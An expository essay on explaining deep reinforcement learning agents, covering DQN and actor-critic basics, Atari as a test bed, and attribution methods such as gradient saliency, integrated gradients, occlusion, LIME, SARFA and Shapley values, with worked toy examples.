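# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents by reconstructing their actions

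## Deep reinforcement learning agents and how feature attribution scores their inputs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent's environment changes and returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network maps the agent's observations to actions. These agents can play video games, drive simulated cars and move simulated limbs, but people can tell almost nothing from the network's weights about why an agent took a particular action.

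One way to explain an agent's choices is feature attribution, a tool from image classification that scores how much each input feature contributed to a chosen output of the network. It was developed mainly for classifiers and has problems when applied to agents. Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the agent's choices, and study that instead. In *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches by computing an agent's probable action from attribution scores. Understanding their method requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary and a working knowledge of the main attribution methods.

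### States, actions and the value of an action

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$, a description of the current situation, and picks an action $a_t \in \mathcal{A} = \{1, \dots, K\}$ from a fixed list. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward $r_t = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, a single number. In an Atari game the reward is normally the change in score. The probability $p$ depends only on the present state and action. This is the Markov assumption, and it requires the state to contain everything about the past that still matters.

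The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action, or a probability for each action, in a given state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

An agent wants more than the next reward. Its objective is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The Q value is the return that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on:

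$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi\right].$$

So a move that earns nothing at once can have a high Q value, because it leads towards a reward ten steps later. If $Q^*$ stands for the best Q value that any policy could achieve, it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would have no need to plan ahead. It could compare $K$ numbers and take the action with the largest.

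### From game frames to a joystick action

No table could hold the Q values for every possible game screen, so the agent has to estimate them. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to estimate Q values from pixels. They called it the deep Q-network, or DQN.

The network's input starts as a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Preprocessing converts the frame to grey, shrinks it to 110 by 84 and crops out an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The last four squares are stacked to make one state of 28,224 numbers. The first layer of the network passes 16 small filters over the stack, and the second passes 32 filters over the first layer's output. A layer of 256 units then combines the results, and a final linear layer produces an estimated Q value for each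 action. One pass through the network therefore gives the Q values of all actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest. The layer sizes imply about 680,000 adjustable weights, which is very small by present standards but still far too many for a person to read.

The input stacks four frames because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the Markov assumption fails. A Breakout agent in *Pixel to policy* (2023) was poor at sensing the ball's direction from single frames and got better with stacked frames. Stacking also affects explanations, because every moving object appears four times in the input, in slightly different places, and an attribution method scores each appearance separately.

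Training pushes the network's estimate $Q(s, a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is computed using an earlier copy of the weights. The agent stores its recent experience and learns from random samples of it. To keep exploring, it also takes random actions, always at first and later one time in ten. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same training procedure would work on games with very different scoring. The Q values being explained therefore estimate a discounted count of scoring events, in which an event worth 200 points counts the same as one worth 10.

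Actor-critic agents learn the policy directly. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used much the same convolutional layers but gave the network two outputs at the top. The actor outputs a probability for each action. The critic outputs one number, the state value $V(s)$, which is the return to expect from state $s$ under the current policy. The difference

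$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

is the advantage of action $a$, that is, how much better it is than what the policy would get on average. Training estimates the advantage from the rewards that actually arrive and raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. When the agent plays, it samples its action from the actor's probabilities, and the critic has no say. An explanation of an actor-critic agent can thus start from either output, and the two starting points concern different things: what the agent does, and how well it expects to fare.

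### Why Atari became the test bed

Most experiments on explaining deep reinforcement learning agents use Atari 2600 games, run through software that gives agents a uniform interface to the games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced this software in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. They chose Atari to test general competence because the games are varied, hard enough to interest people, and made by outsiders with no stake in any learning algorithm.

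The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 18 possible actions, and many games need fewer (the seven games in the first DQN experiments had between 4 and 18 valid ones). With so few actions, we can score a surrogate by counting how often its output matches the agent's action. Random guessing would be right between one time in 18 and one time in four. The games also show separate objects, such as a ball, a paddle or a ghost, so a person can look at a picture of attribution scores and recognise which objects the bright spots cover, though their judgement of the picture may not be reliable.

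The games are also repeatable. The original console had no source of random numbers, so a given sequence of actions from the start always leads to the same outcome. The software can save the exact state of a game and restore it later, so an experimenter can stop at one moment, change one thing, and play on. It emulates up to 6,000 frames a second, compared with 60 in real time.

In a deterministic game, an agent can score well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence and repeats it. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN 3,501. They then introduced "sticky actions", where the environment has a 0.25 probability at each time step of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one.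 The Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. DQN's scores also changed little in the other four games they tested. An agent that replays a memorised sequence doesn't use the screen, so a picture of which pixels mattered to it would be meaningless. The result gives some reason to think that DQN's choices depend on the screen, at least in those five games.

*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that DQN uses the same architecture and training procedure for every game, but that a network trained on one game plays others poorly. An explanation of an Atari agent therefore always describes one network playing one game.

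### Four ways to score an input

An attribution method needs one number to explain. For a classifier this is usually the score of the winning class. For a DQN the natural counterpart is the Q value of one action. Write $F(s)$ for whatever number the user picks; Chen and colleagues call it the quantity of interest. The method then returns one score per input feature, and laying those scores over the input image gives a saliency map. (Confusingly, many papers also use "saliency map" for the simplest of the methods. That method goes by "gradient saliency" here.)

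Gradient saliency takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

$$g_i(s) = \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial s_i}.$$

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output would change if only that pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated this measure with a linear model, $F(s) = w^{\top}s + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how important the corresponding pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. One backward pass computes all of them.

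A derivative measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. In a linear model with $w_i = 2$ and $s_i = 0$, the output is sensitive to feature $i$, but the feature adds nothing to it. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient by the input and use $s_i \cdot \partial F / \partial s_i$ as the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out a problem with this product in *SmoothGrad*. If the image format encodes black as 0, every black pixel gets a score of zero, so the map for a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball.

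There is a worse problem with gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no credit at all, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1 rather than 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $s'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

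$$\mathrm{IG}_i(s) = (s_i - s'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + \alpha(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the function that flattens, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives 1, so $x$ gets full credit. In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report needing 20 to 300 calls to the network.

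That the score came out as exactly 1 is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(s) = F(s) - F(s').$$

The scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, so for a Q value they divide $Q(s, a) - Q(s', a)$ among the pixels. If the baseline output is near zero, the scores approximately divide the output itself. A black image usually meets this condition for image classifiers, but it is not guaranteed to for an agent, whose network may well compute a substantial Q value for a black screen.

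Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline, but many different divisions satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller variable, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from the economics of cost sharing, gives each variable ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems somewhat subjective. They did prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, the straight line is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness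 claims, and they offer repaired versions based on other sets of axioms. Integrated gradients therefore have useful formal properties, but the scores still depend on choices that the network does not determine.

SmoothGrad deals with a more mundane nuisance, which is that raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient of a class score with respect to a single pixel while they changed the image by amounts too small for a person to notice. The gradient swung widely, although the network classified every one of the images correctly. If the slope at one exact point is partly an accident, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. SmoothGrad therefore adds random Gaussian noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

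$$\mathrm{SG}_i(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(s + \epsilon_j)}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well in the team's experiments, and using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. One can apply the same averaging to other gradient methods, including integrated gradients. The evidence that it helps is mostly visual. The team inspected 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent, but acknowledged that no ground truth exists to check a map against. A cleaner map may or may not be closer to what the network computes.

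The noise can also push pixels out of their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to such samples and measures it at up to about 12.6% in one experiment. Pixels should leave the valid range constantly in a game with a black background, because half of all Gaussian noise around a pixel value of 0 falls below 0. Clipping the noisy images brings them back into range but makes the noise asymmetric.

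Occlusion uses no gradients. One replaces a feature with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the difference:

$$\mathrm{OC}_i(s) = F(s) - F(s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the state with feature $i$ set to the neutral value, commonly zero or random noise. Zeiler and Fergus did this with patches of photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), to see which parts of a scene mattered for its classification. Chen and colleagues also define a version for groups of features, which removes $N$ of them together and credits each with $1/N$ of the difference.

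Occlusion is appealing because each score measures how much the output actually changed when a feature was removed. But it is slow, since scoring each of a DQN's 28,224 inputs separately would take 28,224 extra runs of the network for a single state. The altered images may also look like nothing in the training data, in which case the output may change only because the input is unusual. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about tests of attribution that scramble pixels, and it also applies to occlusion.

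Occlusion scores need not add up to a particular total either. In the example of the minimum of 1 and 3, setting either variable to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each variable scores 1, for a total of 2. Three defensible methods thus give three different pairs of scores for the minimum of two numbers, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (1, 1).

### Raw Q values or probabilities

With an agent there is a further choice to make, between explaining the Q value of an action and explaining its probability after a softmax, the function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

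$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Choosing whether to explain a raw Q value or a probability changes the meaning of the scores. A raw Q value involves only one action, while a probability involves all of them and can rise because the other actions got worse. Simonyan and colleagues faced the same choice when they generated images that a classifier would score highly for a given class. They maximised raw scores because a class probability can be increased by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the image to concentrate on the class in question. For an agent, the probability may well be the better choice, since a decision is a comparison between actions.

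Calculus shows what the softmax does to a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial P(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i} = P(a \mid s)\left[\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i} - \sum_b P(b \mid s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,b)}{\partial s_i}\right].$$

The bracket compares the feature's effect on this action with its average effect on all actions. A feature that raises every Q value equally gets a score of zero. When one action has a probability close to 1, the whole expression approaches zero for every feature, so gradient maps fade.

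The softmax is part of the agent in an actor-critic network, but whoever explains a DQN adds it, because the DQN itself just picks the action with the largest Q value. If two actions' Q values differ by 0.01, the softmax gives them nearly equal probabilities, while the DQN always picks the one with the higher value.

### A worked example

All of this is easier to see with an agent small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that it has two actions, left and right, and three input features: whether there is a pellet to its left ($s_1$, 1 or 0), whether there is a ghost to its left ($s_2$, 1 or 0), and how many lives remain ($s_3$). Its Q values are linear, with made-up weights:

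$$Q(s, \text{left}) = 4s_1 - 5s_2 + 2s_3 + 1$$

$$Q(s, \text{right}) = s_1 - s_2 + 2s_3 + 1$$

A pellet on the left makes going left attractive, and it also adds a little value to going right, since the agent may come back for it. A ghost on the left is very bad for going left and slightly bad for going right. Having lives left is good whichever way the agent goes.

In the state (1, 1, 2), with a pellet, a ghost and two lives, the Q value of left is 4 − 5 + 4 + 1 = 4 and that of right is 1 − 1 + 4 + 1 = 5, so the agent goes right.

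Occlusion sets each feature to zero in turn and scores it by how much the Q value drops. Without the pellet, the Q value of left drops from 4 to 0, so the pellet scores +4 for left. Without the ghost, it rises from 4 to 9, so the ghost scores −5. Without the lives, it drops to 0, so the lives score +4. The same steps for right give the pellet +1, the ghost −1 and the lives +4.

For integrated gradients, we use (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the integral equals the weight, and each feature's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. The scores are 4 × 1 = 4, −5 × 1 = −5 and 2 × 2 = 4 for left, and 1, −1 and 4 for right, the same as the occlusion scores. They satisfy completeness because both Q values are 1 at the baseline, and the scores sum to 3 = 4 − 1 for left and 4 = 5 − 1 for right.

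The last two columns of the table explain the softmax probability of going right, which is 0.73 in this state and 0.5 at the baseline.

| Feature | Score for Q(left), either method | Score for Q(right), either method | Occlusion score for P(right) | Integrated-gradient score for P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet on the left | +4 | +1 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| Ghost on the left | −5 | −1 | +0.68 | +0.92 |
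| Lives left | +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Someone who looked only at the raw scores for the chosen action would conclude that the agent went right because of its two lives, helped slightly by the pellet and in spite of the ghost. That is an accurate account of why the Q value of right is 5. As an account of why the agent went right it is hopeless: the lives affect both actions equally, the pellet is a reason to go left, and the ghost is what tipped the decision. The probability columns get this correct, with the signs for pellet and ghost reversed. (One could also get there from the raw scores by comparing the two action columns row by row.)

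The softmax is non-linear, so the two methods give different values in the last two columns. The values have the same signs and order but different sizes, and only the integrated gradients sum to the actual change in probability, 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If the game starts with three lives, one might reasonably use three as the baseline for $s_3$ instead of zero. The score for lives then becomes 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 for both actions. The feature counted strongly in favour of each action before and now counts against both, even though the network and the state have not changed.

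### Local and global surrogates

Simonyan and colleagues justified using the gradient by arguing that a linear function can approximate the network near a given image. This linear function is a surrogate for the network. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin developed the idea of a surrogate into a separate method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME only requires the ability to run the network, not access to its gradients or anything else inside it.

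Given one input to explain, LIME first divides it into parts that a person can recognise, which for an image means patches of similar pixels. It then produces many variants of the input with random subsets of the parts blanked out and runs the network on each. It weights the variants by how closely they resemble the original, and finally fits a simple model, usually linear with few terms, to the network's outputs:

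$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} w_s(z)\,\big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ ranges over the variants, $w_s(z)$ weights each variant by its closeness to the original $s$, $G$ is the set of simple models allowed, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of the fitted model are the explanation. LIME would return +4, −5 and +4 for left if applied to the toy agent's Q values with each feature either present or set to zero and no penalty. These are the same scores as before. On a real network, LIME has the same problem with strange inputs as occlusion. It also requires choosing how quickly $w_s$ falls off with distance, and no choice is right in general.

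LIME fits a local surrogate, a model that imitates the network around one input, so each new input needs a new fit. A global surrogate is a single model meant to imitate the network over all the inputs it is likely to receive, such as a decision tree trained to predict the agent's action in any state of the game.

The function that rises to 1 and then stays flat shows how local and global surrogates differ. Around $x = 2$ a perfect local surrogate is the constant 1, and around $x = 0.5$ it is $x$. Each is exact in its own neighbourhood but wrong in the other's. A global surrogate has to cover both, so it equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Two cases are still easy to read, but a global surrogate for a DQN may need thousands. The DQN's owner must then accept either a surrogate that errs in some states or one that nobody can read.

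It also makes a difference what the surrogate is supposed to reproduce. LIME and the gradient approximate a number, $F$. To imitate an agent one needs the action, and this is both less and more to ask. It is less because a surrogate could get every Q value wrong and still rank the right action first. It is more because it takes all the actions at once: one local approximation of a single Q value gives nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues make the connection explicit. They write each gradient-saliency explanation as a linear approximation around the state $s$,

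$$Q(s', a) \approx Q(s, a) + \sum_i (s'_i - s_i)\, g_i(s),$$

and observe that doing so for every action yields a stand-in for the whole policy, which takes the action with the highest approximate value. They expect it to be accurate only for states $s'$ close to $s$. Their own action reconstruction function is neither quite local nor quite global: the rule that turns scores into an action stays fixed for the whole game, while the scores that go into it come from a fresh attribution in every state.

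## Why feature attribution transfers poorly from classifiers to agents

An image classifier assigns one label to an image, and the correct label is usually known. An agent chooses an action whose value depends on what happens over the next few hundred frames, and that action helps create the situation in which it must choose again. Applying feature attribution to an agent means treating its network as a classifier that labels each frame separately with an action. Researchers have found at least five problems with this approach and have developed new methods to address some of them, with uneven success.

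### One action's score leaves out the alternatives

Feature attribution can show which features drove the score of an agent's chosen action, but not why the agent preferred that action to the others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) make this a central complaint in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the toy agent's case, attribution based on the raw scores for the chosen action gave most of the credit to the agent's lives, even though the ghost tipped the decision.

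Two early saliency methods for agents have this problem in different forms. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how far the actor's outputs moved:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2.$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the list of the actor's raw outputs before the softmax, one per action, $I$ is the frame, and $I'$ is the same frame with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$. The squared distance combines the changes in all the actions' outputs into one number. A bright patch means that blurring there changed the output, but the map doesn't show which action the patch favoured, or whether it counted for or against the one taken. In the same year, Rahul Iyer and colleagues masked whole objects and recorded the drop in the Q value of the chosen action. This is occlusion applied to objects,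 and it would credit the toy agent's lives just as before.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both failures with a chess position. The program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps black's rook and queen. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop, so the knight is part of the reason for the move. White's queen is irrelevant to the move, but removing it makes every white move worse, so both earlier methods mark it as important. Removing the black pawn on c6 doesn't change the value of moving the bishop to b6, but it makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive. This changes the list of outputs, so the method of Greydanus and colleagues highlights the pawn.

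Puri and colleagues' remedy is SARFA, short for specific and relevant feature attribution. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $s'$ the state with feature $f$ removed or blurred. The specificity term is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action,

$$\Delta p = P(\hat a \mid s) - P(\hat a \mid s'),$$

which is the occlusion score for that probability. The queen therefore drops out, just as the toy agent's lives did. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the Q values of the rest, and compares the resulting distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ before and after the change:

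$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\|\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}.$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. So $K$ is 1 if removing the feature leaves the other actions in the same proportions, and falls towards 0 if it reshuffles them. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

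$$S[f] = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

To see what each term does, suppose an agent has three actions with Q values 2, 1 and 1 and takes the first.

| What the feature does | Q values without it | Drop in chosen Q value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports only the chosen action | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Helps every action equally | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
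| Holds back one alternative | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The second feature drops out, as it should. The third corresponds to the pawn, which Puri and colleagues want to remove from the map, but the formula barely does so here. The third feature's score is 79% of the first's with $\Delta p$ alone and 78% with the full formula, so the softmax accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two scores.

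It's also not obvious that an explanation should leave out the pawn on c6. If somebody asks why Stockfish didn't play its bishop to b4, the pawn is relevant because it made that move worse. SARFA is designed to find what supports the chosen action specifically, so its relevance term plays down the features that explain why an alternative wasn't chosen, a question that attribution had already left open.

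SARFA's chess results are good, but they measure how much its maps help people solve puzzles, which is slightly different from how well the maps explain the program's moves. Forty players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000 (strong amateurs) worked on 15 puzzles, with or without a saliency map of the position. They solved 56.67% without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps, 40.84% with the blur method's and 24.60% with the object method's. (The paper's text describes the object method's maps as marginally better than none, but its table shows they were worse.) Each puzzle has one correct move, so a map of the pieces that matter for that move can be a useful hint whether or not it reflects how the program found the answer.

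Puri and colleagues also had three experts mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and compared the markings with SARFA's scores. The area under the curve was 0.92, meaning that a piece the experts considered important would outscore one they did not about 92% of the time. This result, too, measures agreement with people. Most of the chess results come from Stockfish 10, which is a search program with a heuristic evaluation of positions, not a trained agent. For Atari, the evidence consists of example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, in which SARFA highlights fewer regions than the blur method. Highlighting fewer regions makes an explanation easier to read, but nobody checked whether it was also more accurate.

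### Inputs that the game never produces

Occlusion, SARFA and integrated gradients all run the network on altered inputs. For photographs, the all-zero baseline can naturally be read as a black picture, but Chen and colleagues point out that it has no such reading for a game state. In one version of their Pac-Man game, the state is a stack of grids of zeros and ones that mark where each kind of game element is. If 1 stands for presence, the all-zero state is a maze with no food, no ghosts and no Pac-Man. The network never saw such a state in training, and it isn't clear what the Q value of going west would mean without a Pac-Man to move. The points halfway along integrated gradients' path are no better, because they mark a ghost's position with 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

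Greydanus and colleagues make a related objection to gradients. A small step in the direction of the gradient tends to turn a realistic frame into an unrealistic one, so the gradient may report the network's sensitivity to changes that have no physical meaning. Covering part of the frame with a grey square has its own drawback, because the square brings in new edges and a new colour. They chose a blur because it should remove information without adding any:

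$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M.$$

$A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M$ is a mask that is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 over a few pixels around it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is the original frame, blurred only around $(i,j)$. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score for every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of an 80 by 80 frame took 256 runs of the network.

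Blurring the ball in Pong produces a more realistic frame than covering it with a grey square, but the game never draws a blurred ball. Puri and colleagues, who use the same blur for Atari, acknowledge that SARFA can also produce invalid states. Unless the user forbids it, the method will remove the king from a chessboard or the paddle from Pong. They also note that because SARFA works by removing things, it cannot give credit to an empty square, though an open file or a gap is often the reason for a move in chess or Go.

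Shapley values offer a more thorough solution. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of ⅓ despite the difference in size. In general, the value of player $i$ is its average contribution when the players join one at a time in random order:

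$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $n$ players and $v(C)$ is the payoff that the group $C$ achieves. To explain an agent, the features take the place of the players, and $v(C)$ becomes the output when only the features in $C$ are known.

But a trained network has no output for half a state. *ReShap* (2026) warns that simply masking the missing features can produce states outside the range the agent normally meets, and so unreliable scores. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging over real states. For the probability of action $a$ they use

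$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s'),$$

where $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent, following its own policy, is in state $s'$, given that the features in $C$ have their present values. If all we know is that there is a ghost on the left, $v(C)$ is the average probability of going right over all the situations with a ghost on the left that the agent actually gets into. Specialists call such scores on-manifold, because every state involved is one that can occur.

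Shapley values computed this way can credit a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose an agent fires whenever a warning light is on, the light is on half the time, and a buzzer sounds exactly when the light is on. The network has no connection to the buzzer. With the light on, the probability of firing rises from an average of 0.5 to 1. Learning about either the light or the buzzer is enough to produce the whole rise, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25. Occlusion would correctly give the buzzer nothing, but only by running the network on a state with the light on and the buzzer off, which never occurs. Features in games are often correlated like this, so whoever picks a method has to decide whether it is worse to credit unused features or to run the network on states that never occur.

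Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes too much computation, because the sum runs over every subset of the features, and for a DQN's 28,224 inputs the number of subsets has about 8,500 digits. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the averages and another to output the Shapley values directly, so a new state can be explained without redoing the whole calculation. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights, but neither condition is guaranteed in practice.

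### Distant objects with high scores

Chen and colleagues noticed that food and ghosts on the far side of the Pac-Man maze often received higher attribution scores than those next to the agent. This looks wrong, because Pac-Man needs many steps to reach them. The researchers tested whether the distant features mattered by altering all the features at a given distance together and recording how often the network's chosen action changed. Across 6,000 states from 20 rounds, changing features far from the agent rarely altered the action. An attribution map can therefore give its highest scores to features that have almost no influence on the next move.

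The scores may still accurately show what affects the Q values, even when it doesn't affect the choice of move. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Chen and colleagues used for their Pac-Man agent, a pellet 20 steps away still adds 36% of its reward to a Q value. If it adds about the same amount to the Q values of all four moves, it affects the agent's direction as little as lives did for the toy agent. Computing the scores from action probabilities instead of raw Q values should remove much of this shared effect, but it won't correct scores that are high because the altered input was strange.

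Chen and colleagues go further and require an explanation to rely more on features the agent can readily interact with, according to a hand-written measure called reachability. They want explanations to agree with what people know about the game, because otherwise users will not find them convincing. I would be wary of this as a general rule, because an agent can have bad reasons for its actions, and its owner most needs to find those. Greydanus and colleagues had an agent that played the racing game Enduro badly. Their map was bright on the distant mountains and dark on the nearby car the agent should have been avoiding. A method that discounts distant features in advance would have been more likely to miss this fault.

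### Rewards come later and no action has a correct label

A classifier is trained on images labelled with the right answer, but an agent has only rewards, which may arrive long after the action that earned them. In many frames, several actions would do equally well. While the ball in Breakout is rising, moving the paddle has no consequence, so there may be no particular reason for a step to the left. Puri and colleagues avoided this problem by using puzzles with a single correct move, but most positions in an ordinary game don't have one. Another response, called reward consistency, is to judge an explanation by whether it preserves the agent's reward, regardless of the exact actions.

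The delay also limits what attribution can explain. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, observe that attribution identifies what in the present situation drives an action, but not what the action is meant to achieve. They argue that nobody can recover the intended outcome from the Q values afterwards. In their example, the agent first goes up or down. Either way, its next action earns 2 if it chooses well and 1 if it doesn't. Without discounting, both first moves have an optimal Q value of 2 and the starting state also has a value of 2, so nobody can tell from these values which route the agent will take.

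Strictly, the proof covers only environments with more than one best policy, and it concerns what one can infer from values alone. Someone with a copy of the game can let the agent play on and watch. Yau and colleagues reply that this shows what happens when the agent plays, which can differ from what it learned to expect in training. Their own solution is to record the expectation while the agent learns. Alongside each Q value they keep a belief map $H(s,a)$, which holds the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to visit every state and action from there on. Each update to the Q value comes with a matching update to the map:

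$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma H(s_{t+1}, a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q value in the next state. Multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing gives the exact Q value, provided the agent stores its values in a table and everything starts at zero.

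In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience. The weaker agent's map put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, which explains why it stopped too early. An attribution map of the current cards would not have shown this. But the exact guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, the experiments used only three small environments, and the method can't explain an agent already trained without it.

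Shapley values offer another way to deal with the delay, if the user defines $v(C)$ carefully. Beechey and colleagues separate three targets: behaviour (the probability of an action), prediction (an estimate of future reward, such as a critic's output) and outcome (the reward the agent actually collects). For the outcome, $v(C)$ is the expected return if the agent acts on only the features in $C$ whenever it is in the state under study and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

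Attributions for an agent's prediction, behaviour and outcome can differ completely. The toy agent's lives raise its predicted return but don't affect its choice, so they get credit for the prediction and none for the behaviour (assuming that the features vary independently). If an agent at a fork goes left when the floor is blue and right when it is red, and both routes give the same return, the colour gets all the credit for the behaviour and none for the outcome.

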